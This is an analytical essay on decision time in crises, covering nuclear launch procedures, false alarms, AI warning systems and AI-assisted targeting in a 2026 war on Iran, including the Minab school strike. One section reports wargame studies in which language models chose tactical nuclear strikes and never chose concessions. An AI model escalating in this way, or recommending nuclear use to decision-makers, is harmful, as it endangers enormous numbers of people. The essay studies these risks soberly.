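The London newspapers had the story two days later, and the British government drafted an ultimatum. Ministers sent the draft to Queen Victoria for approval, and her husband, Prince Albert, softened it to leave President Lincoln room to give way. The text then went by ship to Washington, where the northern celebrations had begun a month earlier. The British minister there, Lord Lyons, gave the secretary of state, William Seward, seven days to reply, and Seward stalled for as long as he could, according to the National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Trent Affair*. On Christmas Day, 47 days after the seizure, Lincoln's cabinet met to consider Seward's 26-page answer. The answer offered no apology but said that Wilkes had acted without orders, and the United States released the envoys.

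The delay allowed the cost of a war with Britain to become apparent. Americans had begun to cash in their government bonds, which threatened the money Lincoln needed to fight the South. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Trent Affair* credits slow news and Prince Albert's editing for the peaceful outcome, but gives most weight to the cost of a second war. Albert could soften the British ultimatum because someone outside the cabinet had to see it before it was sent, and that review would have been possible even with a working transatlantic cable.

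Britain and the United States may never have been as close to war as they seemed. The British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had grown cautious since the Crimean War, and the troops he sent to Canada were meant to defend it, according to *Lessons in Diplomacy* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2017). If so, slow mail made it easier for cautious leaders to settle the dispute, but it did not prevent a war.

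### Faster news and late news

*Under the Wire*, by the US State Department historian David Paull Nickles, is the main history of the telegraph's effect on diplomacy. Nickles finds that faster disputes invited more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed governments towards war when a crisis developed over a shorter time. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he also studied the pre-telegraph British-American crisis of 1812 and concluded that the telegraph did not always take away diplomats' freedom of action.

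TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* gives the Franco-Prussian crisis of 1870 as an example of the harm telegraphy could do. France objected to a relative of the Prussian king taking the Spanish throne, and on 12 July the candidate's father withdrew his son's candidacy. The French government then told its ambassador to demand a guarantee that nobody would ever renew it. The king refused, Bismarck published a sharpened account of the exchange, and France declared war on 19 July. The article suggests that older, slower procedures might still have settled the dispute. It also blames French politicians who wanted to humiliate Prussia, and slower diplomacy would have delayed them without changing that aim.

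Slow news did harm in 1812. The United States resented British orders that restricted neutral trade with Napoleon's Europe, and Congress declared war on 18 June. Two days earlier, a British minister had told Parliament that the government would suspend the orders, and it did so on 23 June, but news took weeks to cross the Atlantic by ship. If the announcement had arrived by telegraph, Congress would have had a good reason to wait. The war might still have happened, because President Madison kept fighting after he heard of the change, partly over the Royal Navy's practice of forcing sailors from American ships into its service.

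Slow mail delays both concessions and insults. The delay helps when the news is likely to inflame people and does harm when the news would have satisfied them, and nobody can choose in advance which messages will travel slowly.

### July 1914

The crisis that led to the First World War lasted more than twice as long as the Cuban missile crisis. An assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July and allowed 48 hours for a reply. In those 25 days, Austro-Hungarian ministers obtained a promise of German support and wrote terms that they expected Serbia to reject. They also delayed the ultimatum until the French president and premier had left St Petersburg, so that French and Russian leaders could not agree on a joint response in person.

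The long delay therefore gave anyone who might have objected very little time to deliberate. Martel's *The month that changed the world* describes how the other governments reacted on 24 July. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, accused the Austrian ambassador of setting fire to Europe. The French leaders were at sea with unreliable wireless, which left foreign policy to the inexperienced minister of justice. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed that Britain, Germany, France and Italy mediate together, but the prime minister saw no reason for Britain to be more than a spectator. Nothing the Austrians or Germans heard from London or Paris that day made them reconsider.

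Slow mobilisation made the crisis of 1914 worse. Armies took weeks to call up reservists and move them by rail, which might have left time to negotiate if Germany had not planned to defeat France before Russia finished mobilising. German generals therefore thought they lost a day for each day that Russia prepared. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on Russia two days later. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, the United States could spend two weeks assembling an invasion force without giving the Soviet Union a comparable reason to attack first.

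### India and Pakistan

Gunmen attacked the Indian parliament on 13 December 2001. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and ordered its army to the border. Its armoured strike corps, stationed far from the frontier, took about three weeks to get there. By then Pakistan had moved its own forces, and American and British officials were pressing both governments to hold back. On 12 January Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, announced a ban on two of the militant groups. The armies faced each other for ten months, through a second war scare in May and June, before India began to withdraw.

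Many Indian officers concluded that they had lost the chance to punish Pakistan because the army mobilised too slowly. In 2004 the army set out a new doctrine, Cold Start, in which smaller formations near the border would attack within days, so that outsiders would not have time to mediate as they had during the mobilisation.

The fighting in 2025 moved much faster once it began. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May. The two sides exchanged drones, missiles and air attacks for four days and hit each other's air bases. They agreed to stop on 10 May, after American officials urged them to and their military operations chiefs spoke by telephone. India disputes that the United States mediated.

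India took 15 days to strike in 2025, not much less time than its strike corps had needed to reach the border in 2002. But the 2025 delay came from the government's preparations and choices, and India did not have to mass the weapons it used at the border first. Foreign governments had days, not months, to intervene after the first exchange of fire. The ceasefire suggests that a fast conflict need not run out of control, although four days of fighting between two nuclear powers is thin evidence that the next conflict will end as quickly.

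### Evidence from larger comparisons

Length alone does not separate the wars from the settlements.

| Crisis | Interval | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trent affair, 1861 | Seizure of the envoys to the US cabinet meeting | 47 days | Settlement |
| July 1914 | Assassination to Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia | 30 days | War |
| Cuba, 1962 | Kennedy learns of the missiles to Khrushchev's acceptance | 12 days | Settlement |
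| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | Attack on parliament to start of Indian withdrawal | About 10 months | No war |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Attack near Pahalgam to first Indian strikes | 15 days | Four days of fighting |

The political scientist Ole Holsti compared the crises of 1914 and 1962 in *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972), partly by coding what leaders wrote in their letters and telegrams. As tension rose in 1914, leaders wrote more about the shortage of time, and they came to see their own choices as narrowing while their opponents still had several. In 1962 both leaders tried to slow events down. The comparison suggests that time pressure might do harm by making people believe they have no alternative, but it covers only two crises, which also differed in their weapons and in the number of governments involved.

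The International Crisis Behavior project catalogues 496 international crises since 1918. *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) analysed 475 of them. Human coders and a language model broke each crisis into a sequence of actions, such as a threat, a mobilisation or a meeting. The study then estimated whether each kind of action shortened or lengthened the rest of the crisis. The results support neither the classic theory that threats make an opponent back down nor the classic theory that threats provoke a harsher reply.

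These data do not measure whether extra time prevents war. Douglass and colleagues treat an action as escalatory if it prolongs a crisis, so a foreign minister who stalls for a week to let tempers cool could count as escalating. The project also counts a government as being in crisis only if it believes it has limited time to respond, so the data include no crises without time pressure for comparison.

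### Why delay may look more helpful than it was

Long crises may end peacefully more often because they were milder from the start. Suppose delay has no effect, and that of 100 crises, 50 are mild and lead to war 10 per cent of the time, while 50 are severe and lead to war 60 per cent of the time. If leaders let most of the mild crises drag on and hurry through most of the severe ones, the long crises will still lead to war less often than the short ones.

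| | Mild crises | Severe crises | Wars | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 per cent |
| Short | 10 | 40 | 25 | 50 per cent |

Among these crises, war would be two and a half times as common after the short ones as after the long ones, although length had no effect on whether war followed. Comparing only crises of equal severity would remove this misleading pattern, but historians find it hard to judge how severe a crisis was without thinking of how it ended. War also shortens crises, since a dispute that might have lasted a month becomes a five-day crisis if one side attacks on the fifth day.

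Luck makes it hard to judge whether delay prevented a nuclear war. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, rejects the old account in which cool heads won the Cuban crisis, and points to base commanders and submarine captains who stopped mistakes from spreading. He cites an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver that the chance of a large-scale nuclear war is about 0.35 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years is about 76 per cent, and at 1 per cent a year it would still be about 45 per cent. Eighty years without such a war are therefore weak evidence that leaders handled their crises well, or that delay saved them.

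Waiting is more dangerous once forces are on alert. If the chance of a serious accident were 1 per cent a day, it would be nearly 6 per cent over six days. On 27 October 1962, five days after Kennedy's broadcast, a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, American fighters with nuclear missiles took off to protect it, and the captain of Vasily Arkhipov's submarine ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In the first six days of the crisis, the president had time to deliberate at much lower risk because his advisers argued in secret and most units kept to their usual routines.

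Time also helps only if people use it to disagree. The US government spent about a year planning the 1961 landing at the Bay of Pigs, in which Cuban exiles failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. Robert Kennedy remembered almost unanimous support for the plan, and if any of the most senior officials opposed it, they did not say so. He had watched advisers adjust their opinions to what they thought a president wanted to hear. One cabinet officer agreed on a recommendation with him, then minutes later argued fervently for the opposite after sensing which way the president was leaning. After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy suggested appointing a devil's advocate whenever nobody objected to a plan. He wrote that they obviously did not need one during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

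## Nuclear warning and the minutes before a launch decision

President Kennedy's advisers argued about the missiles in Cuba for six days before the public knew of them. A president who learned that missiles were already in the air would have only minutes to decide how to respond. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer who later became a researcher at Princeton, wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that missiles fired from the other side of the planet can reach US territory in 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines stationed closer in 15.

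The flight time of an enemy's missiles sets a deadline because the United States keeps the option of *launch under attack*, which means firing its land-based missiles after an enemy has launched but before the enemy's warheads destroy them in their silos. Nobody can call the missiles back if the warning is false.

### From detection to launch

Satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars pick up the missiles later, once they climb above the horizon. Officers at the warning centres compare the reports and judge whether an attack is under way. If it seems to be, the military connects the president and senior advisers in an emergency conference, usually by secure telephone. The head of Strategic Command then briefs the president on the options and their consequences. In some high-threat situations, Blair wrote, the briefing may last only 30 seconds, after which the president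 may have to "deliberate and decide" in six minutes or less.

The Pentagon's war room then asks the president for an identifying code, which takes a few seconds, and sends the order to the crews within a couple of minutes. Land-based crews can launch 60 seconds after the order arrives and submarine crews in 12 minutes, according to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*. Blair estimated that as many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president's decision. A submarine hidden at sea can wait for months, so the time pressure comes mainly from the silos and the vulnerable communications links that carry the order.

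Subtracting Blair's figures from the flight times gives the time left for everything before the briefing.

| Step (minutes) | Missile from the other side of the planet | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, assessment and gathering the advisers (what is left over) | 18.5 | 3.5 |
| Briefing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Presidential decision | 6 | 6 |
| Sending the order | 2 | 2 |
| Launching the land-based missiles | 3 | 3 |
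| Total flight time | 30 | 15 |

Other estimates divide the half-hour differently. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows more time for checking whether the attack is real and leaves the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. Blair himself told The Japan Times in 2017 that the limit was 10 minutes. Andrew Brown, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, subtracts only the time taken by launch procedures, which leaves 28 minutes for warning, command and decision together before a land-based launch and 18 before a submarine launch. These are calculations from procedures and flight times, and no president has ever had to make this decision.

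The president may also have no adviser present to question the decision. Blair reported that in exercises, and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Those who do join can advise but have no veto, and the order does not need confirmation, even from the defence secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command.

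The procedure also pushes the president towards launching. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces, as saying that planners had built a system that drove the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Officers call this pressure "jamming" the president. Barack Obama told the Pentagon to find ways to increase warning and decision time, but Blair wrote that exercises still included jamming. NTI's *New Interactive* quotes General Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying that the launch system "is not designed to debate the decision". Waiting until warheads land before retaliating would give the president more time and reduce the danger from a false alarm, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, but the United States would first suffer a catastrophic nuclear explosion on its territory.

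Before the conference begins, the officers who assess the warning can stop the process by reporting that the alarm is false, as officers did in 1979 and 1983.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, simulated attack data from a test entered the live missile warning system, and screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, about ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft left without him. The alarm lasted about six minutes. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alarm in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

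Officers exposed the error by checking the satellites and radars directly, and none had detected a missile. This was strong independent evidence because the fault lay between the sensors and the screens. The check worked, but it took nearly twice the three and a half minutes available in a submarine attack, according to the table. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false attacks on the screens, and the sensors again showed nothing.

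Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko, a new Soviet system of warning satellites, falsely reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received Oko's data, told his superiors within minutes that the system had malfunctioned. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

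Petrov explained his reasoning in later interviews, including with *The Washington Post* in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave most Soviet forces able to retaliate. He also distrusted Oko, which had entered service only recently. Other operators had not confirmed any missiles, but this was weak evidence of a false alarm because ground radars could not yet have seen missiles launched from the United States a few minutes earlier. Petrov said he had put the odds at about even. He was sure the alarm was false only after 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

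Petrov's main argument would have failed in 1979, when the screens showed hundreds of missiles rather than five. It would also have failed against a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at Moscow. Another officer might have trusted the computer, as the instructions required.

It is also uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war. Horowitz thinks that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on satellite data alone. Petrov could only report to his superiors, and others would still have had to decide whether to launch.

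According to Blair, even the most serious false alarms of the Cold War never reached the president. More countries now launch missiles, and it is harder to tell which launches are a threat. Presidents have therefore received several warnings of possible attacks while the evidence was still ambiguous.

### Where AI could add or remove minutes

AI can speed up the comparison of evidence, but it cannot always make the evidence arrive sooner. In 1979, a program that constantly compared the screens with the raw sensor data could have reported the mismatch in seconds, saving most of the six minutes the check took. In 1983, faster computing could not have given Petrov the radar evidence he needed, because any missiles would still have been below the horizon.

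AI might also give earlier warning by spotting preparations for an attack, such as mobile launchers leaving their bases. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists better strategic warning among AI's benefits, but also describes new vulnerabilities that could lead to inadvertent escalation. Preparations are weaker evidence of an attack than launches are. Blair pointed out that starting the procedure earlier to relieve the pressure on the president means starting it with more doubt about whether there is a threat.

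Even very accurate software would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 harmless launches a year and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack, so it raises one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 300 a year, and the system never misses one, only about one alarm in 300 is real.

If a second sensor were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, both would raise a false alarm about the same launch only once in a thousand years, so an attack reported by both would be real about three times in four. But if a single program interpreted the data from both sensors, one error in the program could produce both alarms, and the second alarm would add little evidence.

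If a crisis raised the chance of an attack on a particular day to 1 in 100, an alarm that day from the first sensor alone would be real almost four times in five. A false alarm would therefore be most convincing when forces were already on alert.

Nobody could know the software's real error rate in advance, because there are no recordings of large nuclear attacks. Developers would have to train and test it on simulated ones, which Horowitz says raises the risk of hidden flaws. An adversary or third party might also hack the software or feed it false signals. Officers who knew this would need time to check for tampering, and could lose the minutes the software had saved.

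Automation bias could lead officers to save those minutes by not checking. Horowitz also worries that governments with complete trust in the software would employ fewer watch officers.

AI could also make leaders hurry without changing the warning system. Some analysts fear that it will find the submarines and mobile launchers a country relies on to retaliate, or make missile defences good enough to stop the missiles that survive an attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligent AI devised them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) answer that even an unjustified fear could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

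### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kimball (2026) warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that AI could give commanders under pressure a list of responses that leaves out more creative solutions. Researchers have begun to test which options language models choose when nuclear weapons are available.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent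 accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear move with a more violent one. A side won by gaining enough territory or by being ahead at the end.

Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the simulated accidents turned lesser strikes or threats by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

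Nine games had no stated deadline and 12 had a fixed final turn. GPT-5.2 changed most between the two.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Median of its highest move in each game (1,000 is all-out nuclear war) | 175 | 900 |

In Payne's games, a deadline meant that a side that was behind would lose for good if it waited. It did not give the models less time to think, since they went through the same steps on every turn. The results therefore suggest how models act when delay means defeat, but offer no evidence about hurried judgement. Payne also concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so their effects are hard to separate. Unlike GPT-5.2, Claude escalated to about the same level with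 and without a deadline.

In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran five older models in 14-day simulations, in each of which a single model played all eight fictional countries. Every model escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, chose nuclear strikes far more often than the others. Rivera and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

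The results depend heavily on the set-up. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model and cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent by asking it to think about de-escalation before it acted. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Several other models launched in nearly every run, whatever the language.

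The largest test produced far less nuclear use than Payne's. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, each with about 31 moves by the two sides combined. If each move carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. That is still far below 95 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's rules, which gave each model an opponent to beat, or from the choice of models.

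When Jensen and colleagues asked the same model each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser with an hour could repeat the question and notice the disagreement, but an adviser with six minutes would probably see one answer and have no sign that the next might differ.

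Neither Payne's games nor the 2024 simulations show how governments would act. The models did not have to answer to voters, allies or generals, and no officer could refuse their orders. Payne suggests that they may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. The experiments are better evidence of what a decision-support system might recommend, though a military would probably give its software different instructions and information.

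### Pledges of human control

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". All of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made some commitment of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements.

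| Government | Recent statement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | Human judgement plays a decisive role, under strict oversight by the top leadership |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and relevant weapons stay under human control |
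| United Kingdom | AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control of nuclear weapons at all times, however the country uses AI |
| France | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions stay under human control |
| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations | Supports human control and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it |

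In the defence act for the 2025 financial year, the US Congress also made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions.

According to the Arms Control Association, the governments have not agreed on what these commitments mean, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce them. Russia opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear-armed state would keep such a pledge, since a weaker country losing ground might want to automate its response, and the Soviet Perimeter system is a precedent.

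Even if every government kept its pledge, that would not guarantee time to decide. The US Department of Defense's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" requires a person to select the target and authorise the attack. A president who heard a 30-second briefing and chose an option two minutes later would meet that definition. None of the commitments in the table sets a minimum decision time, requires a second source of evidence or obliges the president to consult anyone.

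The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself, so software alone could still judge whether an attack was under way and choose which options to show. The American, British and French paper of 2022 also extends human control to the actions that inform the decision. But it does not specify how closely a person must examine a machine's assessment, so an officer with seconds to approve one might satisfy its wording without having time to find a mistake.

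## Human review of targets chosen with AI

In the 2026 war against Iran, US officers approved thousands of conventional strikes with the help of software that proposed and ranked targets, whereas an officer in a nuclear crisis might have to accept or reject a machine's assessment only once. The military responds to critics that a person approves every target. How much protection that gives depends on what the person can check and whether they have time to check it.

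### How a building becomes a target

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, drawing on an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes targeting as a chain of offices. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff then develop targets by studying satellite images, intercepted communications and other sources to find sites the enemy uses. They enter these in a database of thousands of possible targets and keep separate no-strike lists of places such as schools and hospitals.

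A specialist called a weaponeer then matches each target with a weapon. Staff also make a *collateral-damage estimate*, a prediction of how many civilians the strike would harm, based on the weapon, the time of day and the use of nearby buildings. A military lawyer tells the commander what the legal consequences would be. If the commander approves, planners turn the list into orders for pilots and ship crews.

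Every later step relies on the database entry. If it lists a school as a barracks, the weaponeer picks a weapon for a barracks, the collateral-damage estimate counts no pupils, and the lawyer sees a lawful target. Each person can do their job properly and still pass on the mistake. A further check, called target vetting, tests whether the intelligence itself is accurate, but it is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

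The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, shortens several of these steps.

| Step | What people do | What Maven does |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Find a site and explain its military use | Combines radar, images, communications and public sources, and suggests sites |
| Database entry | Record the site, or put it on a no-strike list | Uses the entries but cannot correct the official database |
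| Choice of weapon, collateral-damage estimate | Pick a weapon and predict civilian harm | Proposes weapons and the unit best placed to strike |
| Legal review | Advise the commander | No confirmed role |
| Approval | Accept or reject the target | Puts the target and the proposed strike on one screen |
| Damage assessment | Judge what the strike did | Goes through damage reports and draws up a new target list |

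Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders now need one system instead of the eight or nine they used to consult (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). They can pick a target and a way to attack it by clicking on a screen. The legal step is the least clear. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth what part AI had played in "making legal determinations" (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*).

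Accounts also differ on what the language model in Maven did. The Decoder repeats press reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helped operators use Maven's other parts but did not itself recommend targets. Most of Maven's functions predate large language models. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It has brought in OpenAI and other companies.

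### Time for each target

A single reviewer working without a break would have had 86 seconds for each of the 1,000 targets of the war's first 24 hours. Fifty reviewers working 12 hours each would have had 36 minutes per target, or 12 minutes if three of them had to examine every target separately.

Nobody had to do it that way, because planners had prepared many of the targets long before. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a target list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers would normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The same fifty people have much more time for review if they start earlier.

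| Review of 1,000 targets by 50 people working 12 hours a day | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| On the day of the strikes | 36 minutes |
| Over the last 48 hours | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Over the 30 days in which forces moved into the region | 18 hours |

The arithmetic therefore gives only bounds on the problem, and the figure of fifty reviewers is an assumption. For the 13,000 targets of the first 38 days, the same group would have had about an hour and three-quarters per target. But the hard cases may allow less time than that average. Analysts can study a fixed building for years, whereas a missile launcher that appears on a road may be gone within the hour. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, so the targets for which the software matters most probably get the shortest reviews.

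Outsiders struggle to find out how long reviews actually take. Early reports on Israel's war in Gaza said officers had only seconds to check the names suggested by Lavender, a system for finding suspected militants. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that this account is probably wrong, and attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

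### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that teachers phoned parents to pick up their children after bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40. One father collected his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and thinks the total could be as high as 168.

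Within two weeks, a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, as Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. The investigating officer sent a first version of the report to CENTCOM in April. In mid-October the Pentagon still had not published it, and Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November elections, according to Bloomberg, as relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The public knows about its contents only from officials who spoke anonymously.

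Their accounts begin more than a decade before the strike. Iran fenced the school off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. In 2019 a US analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual typing. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Decoder, which summarises these findings from the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

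The no-strike list might have caught the error, but it was out of date too. Wes Bryant worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office set up at Congress's direction in 2022. He told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts to the office ended its work on updating the lists. Bryant has an obvious interest in defending his former office, but he also said that people knew the list was out of date while he still worked there. The cuts removed a possible fix for an existing problem. Nobody has shown that a fully staffed office would have updated this entry in time.

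Shortly before the war, senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to three sources in a CNN report summarised in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). Commanders went ahead, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

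### How much was speed and how much was bad data

The error was in the database for years when nobody was in a hurry. If someone had copied the 2019 note across, the school would have come off the list, because targeteers remove a building once they know it is a school. That would not have required any extra time on 28 February.

Haste mattered at the end, when it removed the last chance to find the mistake. Albergotti notes that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer with 36 minutes could have found either piece of evidence if told to doubt the database entry. Reviewers who compared the target only with the database had little reason to doubt the entry.

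The United States had also set the deadline itself. If re-vetting had taken four hours per target, fifty people working 12 hours a day would have needed just under a week for 1,000 targets, and the build-up in the region lasted about 30 days. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had the warning and could have made the time, but put the opening date first. So bad data was the main cause and hurry a contributing one. The anonymous accounts don't establish whether the warnings singled out Minab or covered hundreds of entries at once, which matters because a general warning would have been much easier to dismiss.

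AI's role is disputed. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target list. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups the strike with the US attacks in Afghanistan on a medical facility in 2015 and on a misidentified group in 2021, the second of which killed ten civilians. Those mistakes happened without Maven in its present form. Klare, however, writes that according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the site was on an AI-generated list that people had not supervised adequately. Bloomberg reported in October that the finished inquiry cites overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence and old imagery.

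These accounts can be reconciled. Software that ranks targets from a faulty database will rank a school as a base, and staff who treat the ranking as a check on the database will stop looking. The leaks do not explain "overreliance," so this is a guess at what it means. Defense One goes further, arguing that the failure to validate the target proves Maven had outpaced the people checking it, but neglect or a shortage of trained staff would have produced the same failure. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

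### The slow inquiry

An investigation can prevent the next mistake only if its findings reach the people still choosing targets. The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. Analysts finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. The third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the imagery and other evidence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it, CNN's sources said. They also said that CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it.

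A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay after April came from the need to look further into failures that went back years. If so, the lessons of the first day were still unavailable in finished form during the weeks of strikes that followed. After a missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

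### What CENTCOM changed

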